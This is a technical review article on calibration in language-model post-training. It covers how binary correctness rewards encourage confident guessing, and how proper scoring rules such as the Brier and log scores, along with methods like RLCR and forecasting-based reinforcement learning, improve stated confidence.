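# Calibration-aware rewards and proper scoring rules in language model post-training

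## Calibration, confidence and the rewards used in post-training

A language model is calibrated when the confidence it expresses matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model, mostly rewards correct answers or human approval rather than calibration, and the resulting models tend to express more certainty than their results support. Calibration-aware training changes the reward, or the data behind it, so that an accurate statement of doubt scores better than a confident guess. Much of it borrows proper scoring rules from the statistics of forecasting. A proper scoring rule is a penalty that a forecaster minimizes, on average, by reporting the true probability.

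### Post-training and its rewards

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Post-training is everything after that. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into instruction fine-tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format from examples; preference fine-tuning, which fits responses to what people like; and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

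Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that grades a response. The model writes a complete response to a prompt, the response gets its grade, and the algorithm takes a policy-gradient step ("policy" is the field's word for the model in training):

change in parameters ∝ score × gradient of log π(response | prompt)

Here π is the probability that the model gives to the response, and the score is the reward or an adjusted version of it. A positive score makes the response more likely next time, and a negative score makes it less likely. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the gradient is the same as in ordinary training to imitate a text, except that each generated response is weighted by its reward. The calculation uses only the response and its score.

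In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. If the reward model gives two responses the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A one-point lead therefore corresponds to a 73% probability, and a two-point lead to 88%. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The score can reflect anything that made annotators prefer a response, including a confident tone.

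Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. In one of Lambert's examples, the model has to add up the primes below 20, and a script extracts the final number from its response and compares it with 77. For a programming task, unit tests run the code. The response usually receives a binary correctness reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. "Correct" means that the checker accepted the answer, and checkers can be crude. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and checks answers by exact string match, so a right answer worded differently from the reference scores 0.

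Most of the RLVR experiments on calibration use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each one against the others:

advantage = (r − m) / s

with r the response's own reward, m the group's mean and s its standard deviation, which puts easy and hard questions on a common scale. Take eight responses to one question, two correct and six wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response shares that number. When all eight rewards are equal there is nothing to compare, and the question teaches the model nothing.

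Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without both the reward model and the sampling. It starts from a fixed set of pairs, each with a chosen response c and a rejected response r to the same prompt, and minimizes

−log σ( β · [ log π(c)/π₀(c) − log π(r)/π₀(r) ] )

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before training and β sets how strongly the loss ties the model to that copy. In words, training widens the gap between how much more likely the chosen response has become and how much more likely the rejected one has. The step is largest for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. What DPO teaches therefore depends entirely on who, or what, labelled one response as better.

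### Stated confidence and how to measure it

Stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence, is a probability of being correct that the model writes in its output text, such as a closing line with the number 0.7. Let q be this number, a the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it is wrong) and p the true probability that the answer is correct. Because any particular answer is either right or wrong, p needs interpretation. Damani and colleagues read it as the uncertainty that remains for a predictor with limited information or computation, and in practice researchers can only estimate it as a frequency over many answers.

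Token probabilities are a different signal. A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, compute one form of confidence by multiplying these over the whole response. The product measures how likely the model was to produce this wording, which is related to being right but is not the same thing. A model may spread its probability over five phrasings of a fact that it has right, and each phrasing then looks doubtful. The opposite happens after a long chain of reasoning: once the reasoning has arrived at 42, the token "42" on the answer line is nearly certain, whether or not the reasoning was sound. (Agreement among several sampled answers gives yet another estimate of confidence, at the price of the extra sampling.)

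The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the answers. Suppose a model answers four questions with a stated confidence of 90% and six with 40%, and gets three right in each bin. The gaps are 15 and 10 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 10 = 12 percentage points.

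| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 |
| 40% | 6 | 3 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12, where 0 would be perfect. It counts both the model's overconfidence in the upper bin and its underconfidence in the lower one. The result depends on the choice of bins. The model's average confidence is 60%, the same as its accuracy, so putting all ten answers into a single bin would give an ECE of 0. The direction of the error also matters, so Ma and colleagues also report a positive calibration error, which includes only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. In this example, it is 0.06.

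Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Unlike calibration, it does not depend on the level of confidence. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Six of the ten answers are correct and four are wrong, which makes 24 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 9 pairs, the wrong answer does in 3, and 12 are ties, so the AUROC is (9 + 6)/24 = 0.625, compared with 0.5 for chance.

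Neither measure can replace the other. If the model had stated 60% for all ten answers, its ECE would be a perfect 0, but its AUROC would fall to 0.5 because a reader could no longer use the stated confidence to decide which answers to trust. If it had stated 99% instead of 90% and 98% instead of 40%, the answers would be ranked the same way and the AUROC would still be 0.625, but the ECE would rise to 0.384.

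When a model may decline to answer, evaluators also report coverage, the share of questions it answers, because the model's accuracy means little without it. If the model had declined the six questions where it was only 40% confident, its coverage would be 40% and its accuracy on the remaining four would be 75%. Its forced accuracy, which counts its answers to all ten questions, would still be 60%.

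Damani and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probability in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, after training it on HotpotQA with the binary correctness reward. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, while the average probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72. Both were poorly calibrated, with ECEs of 0.37 and 0.36 respectively. The model's token probabilities therefore held some information about which answers were right that its stated confidence did not reflect.

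### Why the binary correctness reward never punishes a guess

Under the binary correctness reward, a response earns a, which averages p over many attempts. The reward does not depend on the stated confidence q. A correct answer earns 1 even if the model guessed it. A wrong answer earns 0 whether the model stated 99% or 20% confidence, and "I don't know" also earns 0.

Guessing therefore never has a lower expected reward than abstaining. A guess with probability p of being correct earns p on average, while abstaining earns 0. A random guess at someone's birthday has about one chance in 365 of being correct, so its expected reward is about 0.003, which is still more than 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to a student taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank answer.

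The training update can favor guessing over abstaining without the model having to reason about the rewards. Suppose the two correct responses in the earlier group of eight were lucky guesses, and one of the other six was an honest "I don't know". The abstention gets a reward of 0 and an advantage of −0.58, the same as the five wrong answers. Training therefore makes the abstention and the wrong answers less likely, and the lucky guesses more likely. If all eight responses to a question are wrong answers or abstentions, every advantage is zero, so abstaining gets no credit there either.

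The reward also gives no direct training signal for the stated confidence q. Suppose the model writes its answer first and its confidence afterwards. The answer then fixes the reward, whatever the value of q. Lambert shows that subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, because the baseline does not depend on the model's choice. The same algebra applies to the reward itself for the confidence tokens, so averaged over many samples, it does not directly push q towards p or away from it. Stated confidence can still change during training because all tokens depend on the same parameters, but the reward does not steer that change towards p.

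The binary reward affects token probabilities more directly. Every policy that maximizes it puts zero probability on wrong responses to the training questions, and a model trained to such certainty may well be just as certain of wrong answers to new ones. Ma and colleagues argue that, with nothing to preserve variety, maximizing this reward drives the model to put all its probability on a single correct response. That is slightly too strong, because any spread over several correct responses earns the same expected reward.

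When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its positive calibration error on a 2024 competition exam rose from 0.312 to 0.362. In the HotpotQA experiment of Damani and colleagues, the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence on six other datasets averaged 0.46 after training, compared with 0.40 for the base model. On HotpotQA itself, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but accuracy also rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. At that accuracy, a model that claims near certainty on almost every question would have an ECE of about 0.37.

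The binary reward carries some information about p. In the group of eight, two successes give an estimate for p of about 0.25, with a standard error of roughly 0.15. GRPO already computes this average, but only uses it as a baseline and then discards it.

Researchers have changed the objective in four main ways. The first requires the model to state its confidence q and reduces the reward as q moves further from the outcome. The second gives a wrong answer a reward of −λ instead of 0, so guessing can reduce the reward. The third gives "I don't know" a reward between those for a correct and a wrong answer. The fourth builds preference pairs for training from the model's own uncertainty, for example by preferring the hedged response on questions where the model's sampled answers disagree.

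## Scoring rules as rewards for stated confidence

Many penalties that look sensible would teach a model to exaggerate its confidence. The simplest example is the distance |q − a| between stated confidence q and outcome a, where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model gets 70% of some class of questions right. If it states 0.7, its penalty is 0.3 for each right answer and 0.7 for each wrong one, which averages 0.42. If it states 1, its penalty is 0 for each right answer and 1 for each wrong one, which averages 0.30, the lowest average it can get by stating the same confidence on every question.

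### Which penalties make honesty the best report

For a model whose answer is correct with probability p, a penalty S(q, a) has the expected value

p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0)

The rule S is proper if, for every p, this expectation is lowest at q = p. It is strictly proper if no other q does equally well. (The binary correctness reward, under which all reports tie, is proper only in an empty sense.)

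The Brier score (q − a)² has the expected value p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its derivative with respect to q is

−2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q = 2(q − p)

which is negative below p and positive above it, so the minimum lies at q = p. The expectation also equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is the price of an uncertain question, which even an honest model pays, and the second is the price of misreporting.

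The log score charges −log q for a correct answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one. The derivative of its expected value is

−p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q))

which again changes sign only at q = p. A third strictly proper rule, the spherical score, is a reward: the probability given to what happened, divided by √(q² + (1 − q)²). Its expected value is the length of the vector (p, 1 − p) projected onto the direction of (q, 1 − q), and that projection is longest when the two vectors point the same way.

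| Expected penalty when p = 0.7 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.9 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Log | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.76 | infinite |
| Spherical (1 minus the score) | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Absolute error | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

If a model is right with probability p and reports confidence q, its expected absolute error is p + (1 − 2p)q. This is linear in q, so the model minimizes it by reporting 1 if it is right more than half the time and 0 if less.

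Small misreports raise the expected penalty only slightly under a proper rule. If an answer has a 0.70 chance of being correct, stating 0.75 instead of 0.70 raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.0025, while the difference between the two penalties varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 0.046. The average difference becomes as large as its standard error only after about 340 answers. A proper rule puts the optimum at the true probability, but a finite training run may well stop near it instead.

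Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, give the general condition. Let a correct answer earn f(q) and a wrong one g(q). Honest reporting is optimal for every p when some non-negative weight w(q) satisfies

f′(q) = w(q) · (1 − q) and g′(q) = −w(q) · q

The slope of the expected reward is then w(q) · (p − q), so moving q towards p always increases the expected reward. The Brier score has a constant weight of 2, and the log score has a weight of 1/(q(1 − q)), which grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1. The choice of scoring rule therefore determines where on the scale a misreport loses the most reward. Tan and colleagues also cover the case where the model must pick from a fixed list of confidence values. Under mild assumptions, the best report is then one of the two listed values on either side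 of p.

### The steep ends of the log score

The penalty for a wrong answer at 99.9% confidence is 0.998 under the Brier score and 6.9 under the log score. At 100% confidence, the log penalty is infinite, so a single such answer would ruin a training run.

Even when stated confidence is below 100%, the log score can produce a few penalties large enough to dominate a policy-gradient update. If an event doesn't happen, the log penalty for a forecast of 0.999 is 5.3 higher than for 0.8, while the penalty for 0.6 is only 0.22 higher than for 0.5. The first difference is about 24 times the second. Under the Brier score, the differences are 0.36 and 0.11, a ratio of about 3. *Do Your Own Research* (2026), which trains a forecasting model with search tools, prefers the Brier score partly because its bounded range keeps the variance of the policy gradient low.

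Labelling errors make the problem worse. If an exact-match checker rejects a correct answer because of its wording, a model that was rightly confident takes the full log penalty. For this reason, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) train small decision models on the sum of a log and a quadratic score in *Narrow Decision Models*. The log term strongly corrects confident mistakes, and the bounded quadratic term keeps a few mislabelled examples from dominating.

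The usual remedy is to clip q to the range from ε to 1 − ε. With ε = 0.001, the largest penalty is 6.9. Honest reporting remains optimal for any p inside the range, but all reports above 0.999 receive the same reward, so the model has no incentive to distinguish an error rate of one in a thousand from one in a million. The penalty for a wrong answer also remains steep at high confidence, with two-thirds of its range lying between confidences of 0.9 and 0.999.

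### Training on the confidence score alone

*SaySelf* was an early attempt to use such a reward on a language model. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SaySelf*, started from Mistral-7B and 90,000 HotpotQA questions. They sampled 100 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of responses in the correct answer's group as the confidence, rounded to an integer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of where the samples disagreed. After fine-tuning the model on answers, explanations and confidences together, they ran reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization, an older relative of GRPO) on the reward

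1 − 2(q − a)²

This is a rescaled Brier score, so honest confidence maximizes it for any given answer.

The calibration results are hard to compare with later ones because Xu and colleagues use "ECE" for the average of |q − a| over individual answers, without bins. This is the improper absolute error described above, and a perfectly calibrated model with 70% accuracy would score worse on it than an equally accurate one that always claims certainty. On this measure, *SaySelf* scored 0.356 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.667 for asking the untrained model directly. Most of the gain came from fine-tuning, which alone reached 0.370. Xu and colleagues also report a higher AUROC than all their baselines. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 37.1% to 35.9% in the reinforcement learning stage, although average accuracy over six datasets rose from 56.6% to 58.4%.

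They also tried a linear reward, +q for a correct answer and −q for a wrong one, which is improper in the same way as the absolute error. The result on HotpotQA was 0.613 at 37% accuracy, close to the 0.63 that a model would get by always claiming certainty. Impropriety alone does not explain this, because a model that is wrong on most questions would get a higher linear reward by stating a confidence near zero. Training apparently never reached the optimum of that reward either.

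In *SaySelf*, a wrong answer with zero confidence earns a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer with full confidence. If training can change the answer as well as the confidence, accuracy may collapse. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by treating the model's generated answer as part of the prompt and rewarding only the confidence tokens.

Their main experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The model stated its confidence as an integer from 0 to 10, an answer counted as correct if its word overlap with a reference answer exceeded a threshold, and PPO maximized the clipped log score, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A response in the wrong format earned −3. With ε = 0.001, stating 10 rather than 9 pays off only for answers that are right more than 97.8% of the time; under the Brier score with the same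 scale, the switch comes at about 95%. (The clipped formula printed in the paper takes min(1 − q, 1 − ε) for a wrong answer, which still gives log 0 at full confidence. Anyone reusing it needs max(1 − q, ε), which matches the description in the text.)

| Model | ECE before → after | AUROC before → after | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.346 → 0.023 | 0.586 → 0.859 | 63.1% → 63.1% |
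| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 → 0.026 | 0.677 → 0.879 | 66.6% → 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.533 → 0.148 | 0.598 → 0.907 | 41.9% → 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.362 → 0.130 | 0.582 → 0.893 | 52.4% → 52.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.321 → 0.092 | 0.562 → 0.865 | 66.9% → 68.3% |

The rise in AUROC shows that the Llama-3 model became better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, rather than always reporting 6, which would also have brought its ECE near zero. The log score encourages this because a report that follows p from question to question gets a higher average reward than one fixed at the average. Training requires only whether each answer is right or wrong, not the value of p, because the rewards average out over questions that look alike to the model.

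Accuracy barely changed, as expected with frozen answers, except for a 1.6-point drop for Llama-3.1-8B. On QAMPARI, where each question has several answers and the model rates each one, ECE fell from 0.53 to about 0.1 (the paper reports 0.082 in one table and 0.106 in another). The calibration gains partly carried over to medical and common-sense questions. Later work applies a log reward to individual sentences of a longer text.

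Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested a probe, a small separate classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether the answer is correct. A probe takes less compute to train than reinforcement learning does. It had a lower ECE than reinforcement learning on all five models, but reinforcement learning had a higher AUROC on four of them. If a developer only needs a calibrated number next to each answer, the case for reinforcement learning is therefore weaker than the before-and-after figures suggest. Its advantages are better ranking and a model that states its own confidence, with no second system to run.

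### Forecasting, where the probability is the answer

When a model forecasts an event, its answer is a probability, and a = 1 if the event happens. The model cannot change the outcome, so it cannot gain reward by deliberately answering wrong, and a proper score can serve as the whole reward.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained the 14-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Each prompt included news headlines from before the forecast date. The reward was −(q − a)², where q is the stated probability and a is the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and a response without a readable probability earned −1. They started with 10,000 questions and later added 100,000 that a language model had generated from news. The model saw each question once, in chronological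 order, because repeated passes led to severe overfitting.

Standard GRPO made the model overconfident even though its reward was a proper scoring rule. Without safeguards, 39.3% of its forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. Turtel and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's division of rewards by the group's standard deviation. To see how this can cause overconfidence, suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and half of the sampled forecasts are 90% and half are 100%.

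| | Event happens (90%) | Event does not happen (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward of 1 minus that of 0.9 | +0.01 | −0.19 | −0.01 |
| Advantage of forecasting 1, after dividing by s | +1 | −1 | +0.8 |

The raw rewards favour the honest 0.9, because the rare failure carries a large penalty. After the division, both outcomes carry the same weight, and the forecast of 1 is favoured because it is closer to the outcome nine times out of ten. The quantity that drives the update is therefore not proper, even though the scoring rule still is. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division and changed nothing else, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%. However, the model in that run lapsed into gibberish and mixed English with Chinese, so they added penalties for such text when training on the larger dataset.

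The test set contained 1,265 later questions, and a missing forecast was scored as if it were 50%. The best model was trained with ReMax, an algorithm that subtracts a baseline from the reward without dividing by the standard deviation, and it combined seven forecasts per question. Its Brier score was 0.190 and its ECE was 0.062, compared with 0.215 and 0.089 for the model before training and 0.202 and 0.093 for o1, then one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models. The market price at the time of each forecast had a much better Brier score of 0.151. The model's forecasts may still contain some information that the price lacks. In a simulation that used them to place one-share bets on every question, the bets made a profit of $52 on a stake of $433. Nearly all of that profit came from questions where the market price was close to 50%.

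Several groups extended the method in 2026. In January, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) reported in *Future-as-Label* that training Qwen3-32B on resolved events improved its Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error, putting it ahead of Qwen3-235B, a model seven times larger. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains on events that are still open. Its system generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's attempts, and updates the model once the outcomes arrive. Outcomes can't leak into the predictions because they aren't known yet, but the reward is delayed. *Do Your Own Research*, from October, lets Qwen3.5-35B-A3B search for evidence but hides the market price during training, because the model could otherwise score well by copying it. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a documentation page for the company's training service, provides a recipe that applies a strictly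 proper reward to Qwen3.8-27B with only 1,024 training questions.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of scoring rules in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 news-based questions with each of five rewards, keeping all other settings identical and again not dividing by the standard deviation. Two of the rewards come from the beta family, in which the weight w(q) is proportional to q^(α−1)(1 − q)^(β−1). Beta(2,8) puts the most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts the most weight on probabilities near 0.5.

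| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log, clipped at 0.001 | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

The log reward gave the lowest calibration error and the Brier reward the best discrimination, but both gaps are small and the main comparison has one training run per reward. The models also used unequal amounts of computation, with up to seven times as many response tokens in one condition as in another. The Beta(8,8) reward differed more clearly from the others, leaving calibration error close to that of the untrained model. It hardly penalizes misreports near 0 and 1, and many honest forecasts should be low on a test set where only 28.5% of the events happened. All five rules have the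 same optimum, so the difference must come from how training approaches that optimum.

None of these forecasting results shows whether the calibration requires reinforcement learning. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for comparing proper-score training with a separate calibrator fitted to the model's outputs, using the same data, model and computing budget for both.

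### A sampled option and half the Brier gradient

A model that chooses from a fixed list of options doesn't have to write its confidence as text, since it already has a probability for each option. A simple reward can train those probabilities. Let π_i be the model's probability for option i, and let c_i be 1 if that option is correct and 0 otherwise. The model samples an option and receives

r_i = c_i − π_i

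A correct option that the model thought unlikely earns almost 1, and a wrong option that it was sure of earns almost −1. Averaged over the sampling, the policy-gradient step is

Σ π_i (c_i − π_i) ∇log π_i = Σ (c_i − π_i) ∇π_i = −½ ∇ Σ (π_i − c_i)²

The first step uses π_i ∇log π_i = ∇π_i, and the second uses the chain rule. Training on this reward therefore follows, on average, half the negative gradient of the Brier score summed over the options. With two options that sum is 2(q − a)², so the average update follows exactly the negative gradient of (q − a)². Antunes and colleagues credit the observation to the developer of an open reimplementation of Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities over given options instead of text.

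The identity also shows that the binary correctness reward lacks a term that spreads probability across options. With r_i = c_i, the average step is Σ c_i ∇π_i, which keeps pushing the correct option's probability towards 1. Subtracting π_i from the reward adds the missing term, −½ ∇ Σ π_i². Over many similar cases in which option i is correct with frequency p_i, the two terms balance at π_i = p_i.

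The derivation holds only if the algorithm treats the reward r_i as a fixed number, even though r_i contains the model's own probability. Directly maximizing the expected reward Σ π_i (c_i − π_i) gives a different answer. With two options and p = 0.7, the maximum is at 0.6 rather than 0.7.

Sampling also adds noise, which is worth accepting only when the trainer can observe only the chosen option's outcome. Antunes and colleagues give the example of a legal office that sends a court notice to one of its units and learns only whether that unit was the right one. When the correct option is known, the trainer can compute the Brier score over all the options and differentiate it directly, as Antunes and colleagues do with their own labelled data.

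## What training on correctness plus the Brier score achieved

The combined reward with the most published evidence is a − (q − a)², where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. This is the binary correctness reward minus the Brier score. Damani and colleagues call training on it RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). A correct answer earns between 0 and 1, and a wrong one between −1 and 0. If the model states a confidence equal to p, the probability that its answer is correct, its expected reward is p², so it never gains by choosing an answer that is less likely to be correct.

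### The training runs

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no earlier post-training. The model sampled 32 responses per question, and GRPO compared their rewards without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Each response had to give reasoning, an answer, a written analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1, in that order. The model earned a separate reward for following this format. For HotpotQA, the prompt instructed the model to raise specific doubts without suggesting fixes.

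One model trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. A third of the questions kept both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third kept only one, and a third kept neither, so the model regularly had good reason to doubt its answers. The 1,000 test questions kept both paragraphs and were therefore easier than the training mix. A second model trained on 15,000 maths problems from the Big-Math collection, limited to those with numerical answers because errors by the answer checker had made training unstable.

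The comparison model (RLVR) was trained on the same questions with only the binary correctness reward, so it was not trained to state its confidence. To get a confidence estimate, Damani and colleagues appended a sentence saying that thinking time was over and had the model complete it. Some of the gap between RLVR and RLCR may therefore come from RLCR's training in the format.

### In-domain calibration, and the classifiers as rivals

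For a tougher comparison, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a second Qwen2.5-7B to read a question and the RLVR model's response and predict whether the answer was correct. They also tried a linear probe on the RLVR model's internal activations.

| Method | HotpotQA: AUROC | Brier | ECE | Maths: AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| RLVR + probe | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
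| RLVR + classifier | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| RLCR | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| RLCR after warm-up | – | – | – | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The maths columns average three test sets. Accuracy differed by less than a point on both tasks, so the other differences come almost entirely from the confidences.

On HotpotQA, RLCR slightly beat the classifier on all three measures. On maths, the two had the same ECE, but the classifier was clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Plain RLCR's advantage there is that it uses one model instead of two, which roughly halves the cost of running the system.

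A fine-tuning warm-up closed the gap in discrimination. RLCR's written analyses of maths solutions had stayed generic, so Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 of the base model's own solutions, paired with analyses from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, but no confidence numbers from it. The extra discrimination thus depended on help from a stronger model, and the warmed-up model also did worse outside maths.

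Most of the fall in Brier score on HotpotQA, from 0.37 to 0.21, could have come from learning the right average confidence. A model that is right 62.1% of the time and gives a confidence of 0.621 on every question has a Brier score of 0.621 × 0.379 = 0.235. The rest of the fall required distinguishing doubtful answers from reliable ones. RLCR's confidences were spread over the whole scale, with many between 0.4 and 0.8, while nearly all of RLVR's were above 0.9.

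That remainder disappeared on two other models, again trained on the modified HotpotQA questions.

| Model | ECE: RLVR → RLCR | AUROC: RLVR → RLCR | RLCR's Brier score | Brier score of a constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.38 → 0.09 | 0.51 → 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.36 → 0.23 | 0.53 → 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

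RLCR beat RLVR on both OLMo-2 and Qwen3-8B, but always reporting a confidence equal to the model's accuracy would have matched RLCR on OLMo-2 and beaten it on Qwen3-8B. The headline ECE of 0.03 comes from one model on one dataset.

Damani and colleagues also tested whether the answer and the confidence need to be trained together. They took the finished RLVR model and applied the Brier reward only to the analysis and confidence tokens. ECE reached 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. They suggest that RLVR may leave a model with too little variety for further training, or that the two rewards help each other. The runs started from different models, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

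### The reward or the written doubts?

RLCR rewards calibrated confidence and also has the model write about its uncertainty before it states a numerical confidence. To separate the effects of the reward and the written analysis, Damani and colleagues changed the prompts at test time on HotpotQA. They told the RLCR model to skip the analysis and gave the RLVR model the full analysis prompt.

| | Tokens per response | Brier | ECE |
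|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 92 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| RLVR, with analysis | 224 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| RLCR, without analysis | 113 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| RLCR | 249 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Writing out doubts without having trained on the reward improved ECE by only 0.03. Without the analysis, the RLCR model kept most of its advantage and used fewer than half the tokens. But its Brier score of 0.23 was about what a constant confidence would get, so much of the question-by-question information may come from the analysis. Because the RLCR model had still trained with the analysis, the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a model that had never written one.

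Damani and colleagues also tested whether the written doubts contain usable information. They trained classifiers to predict correctness from either RLVR's responses or RLCR's responses with the confidence number deleted. Small classifiers, with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, did better with RLCR's text. The advantage disappeared at 7 billion parameters, presumably because a classifier of that size can spot the weak points in a solution without having them listed.

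### Voting with confidence, and checking it for contradictions

A common way to raise accuracy is to sample several responses and take the most frequent answer. A variant that needs no extra reward model weights each vote by the confidence the model states. Suppose three responses give answer A with confidences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and two give answer B with 0.8 and 0.9. A wins the plain vote by 3 to 2, but B wins the weighted vote by 1.7 to 1.0. Damani and colleagues tested this on seven datasets with the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA. On average, weighting by stated confidence was more accurate than taking a plain vote, choosing the most confident response, or weighting votes by the probability the model gave to its own text.

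Averaging the confidences from several sampled analyses of the same answer improved the Brier score only modestly, because the model mostly gave nearly the same confidence each time. Confidence varied more when the model resampled the whole solution.

A model's confidence in each answer can be steady across samples and still be inconsistent with its confidence in other answers. If a question has one correct answer, and the model gives 0.8 to Paris in one sample and 0.7 to Lyon in another, its confidences add up to 1.5, when they should total at most 1. Damani and colleagues averaged the confidence for each distinct answer and summed the averages. On HotpotQA, the sums for RLCR clustered around 1. On unfamiliar datasets they often exceeded 1, though by less than RLVR's. The reward doesn't discourage this because it is computed for each response separately.

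### Several answers in one response

One remedy is to have the model list the rival answers side by side. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to write K different answers after a single chain of reasoning, each with its own confidence. The reward is

Σ aᵢ − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − aᵢ)²

which is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score. With honest confidence, an answer contributes pᵢ − pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K on average. This rises with pᵢ, so the best list contains the K most probable answers. For questions with a single correct answer, a format rule also kept the confidences from adding up to more than 1.

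On DDXPlus, a set of patient descriptions for which several diagnoses can count as correct, the lists generated with K = 3 contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 from sampling a single-answer RLCR model three times. The lists also used fewer tokens, 510 compared with 1,378. The first answer on the list was correct less often than the single-answer model's, but its confidence was just as well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01 compared with 0.02.

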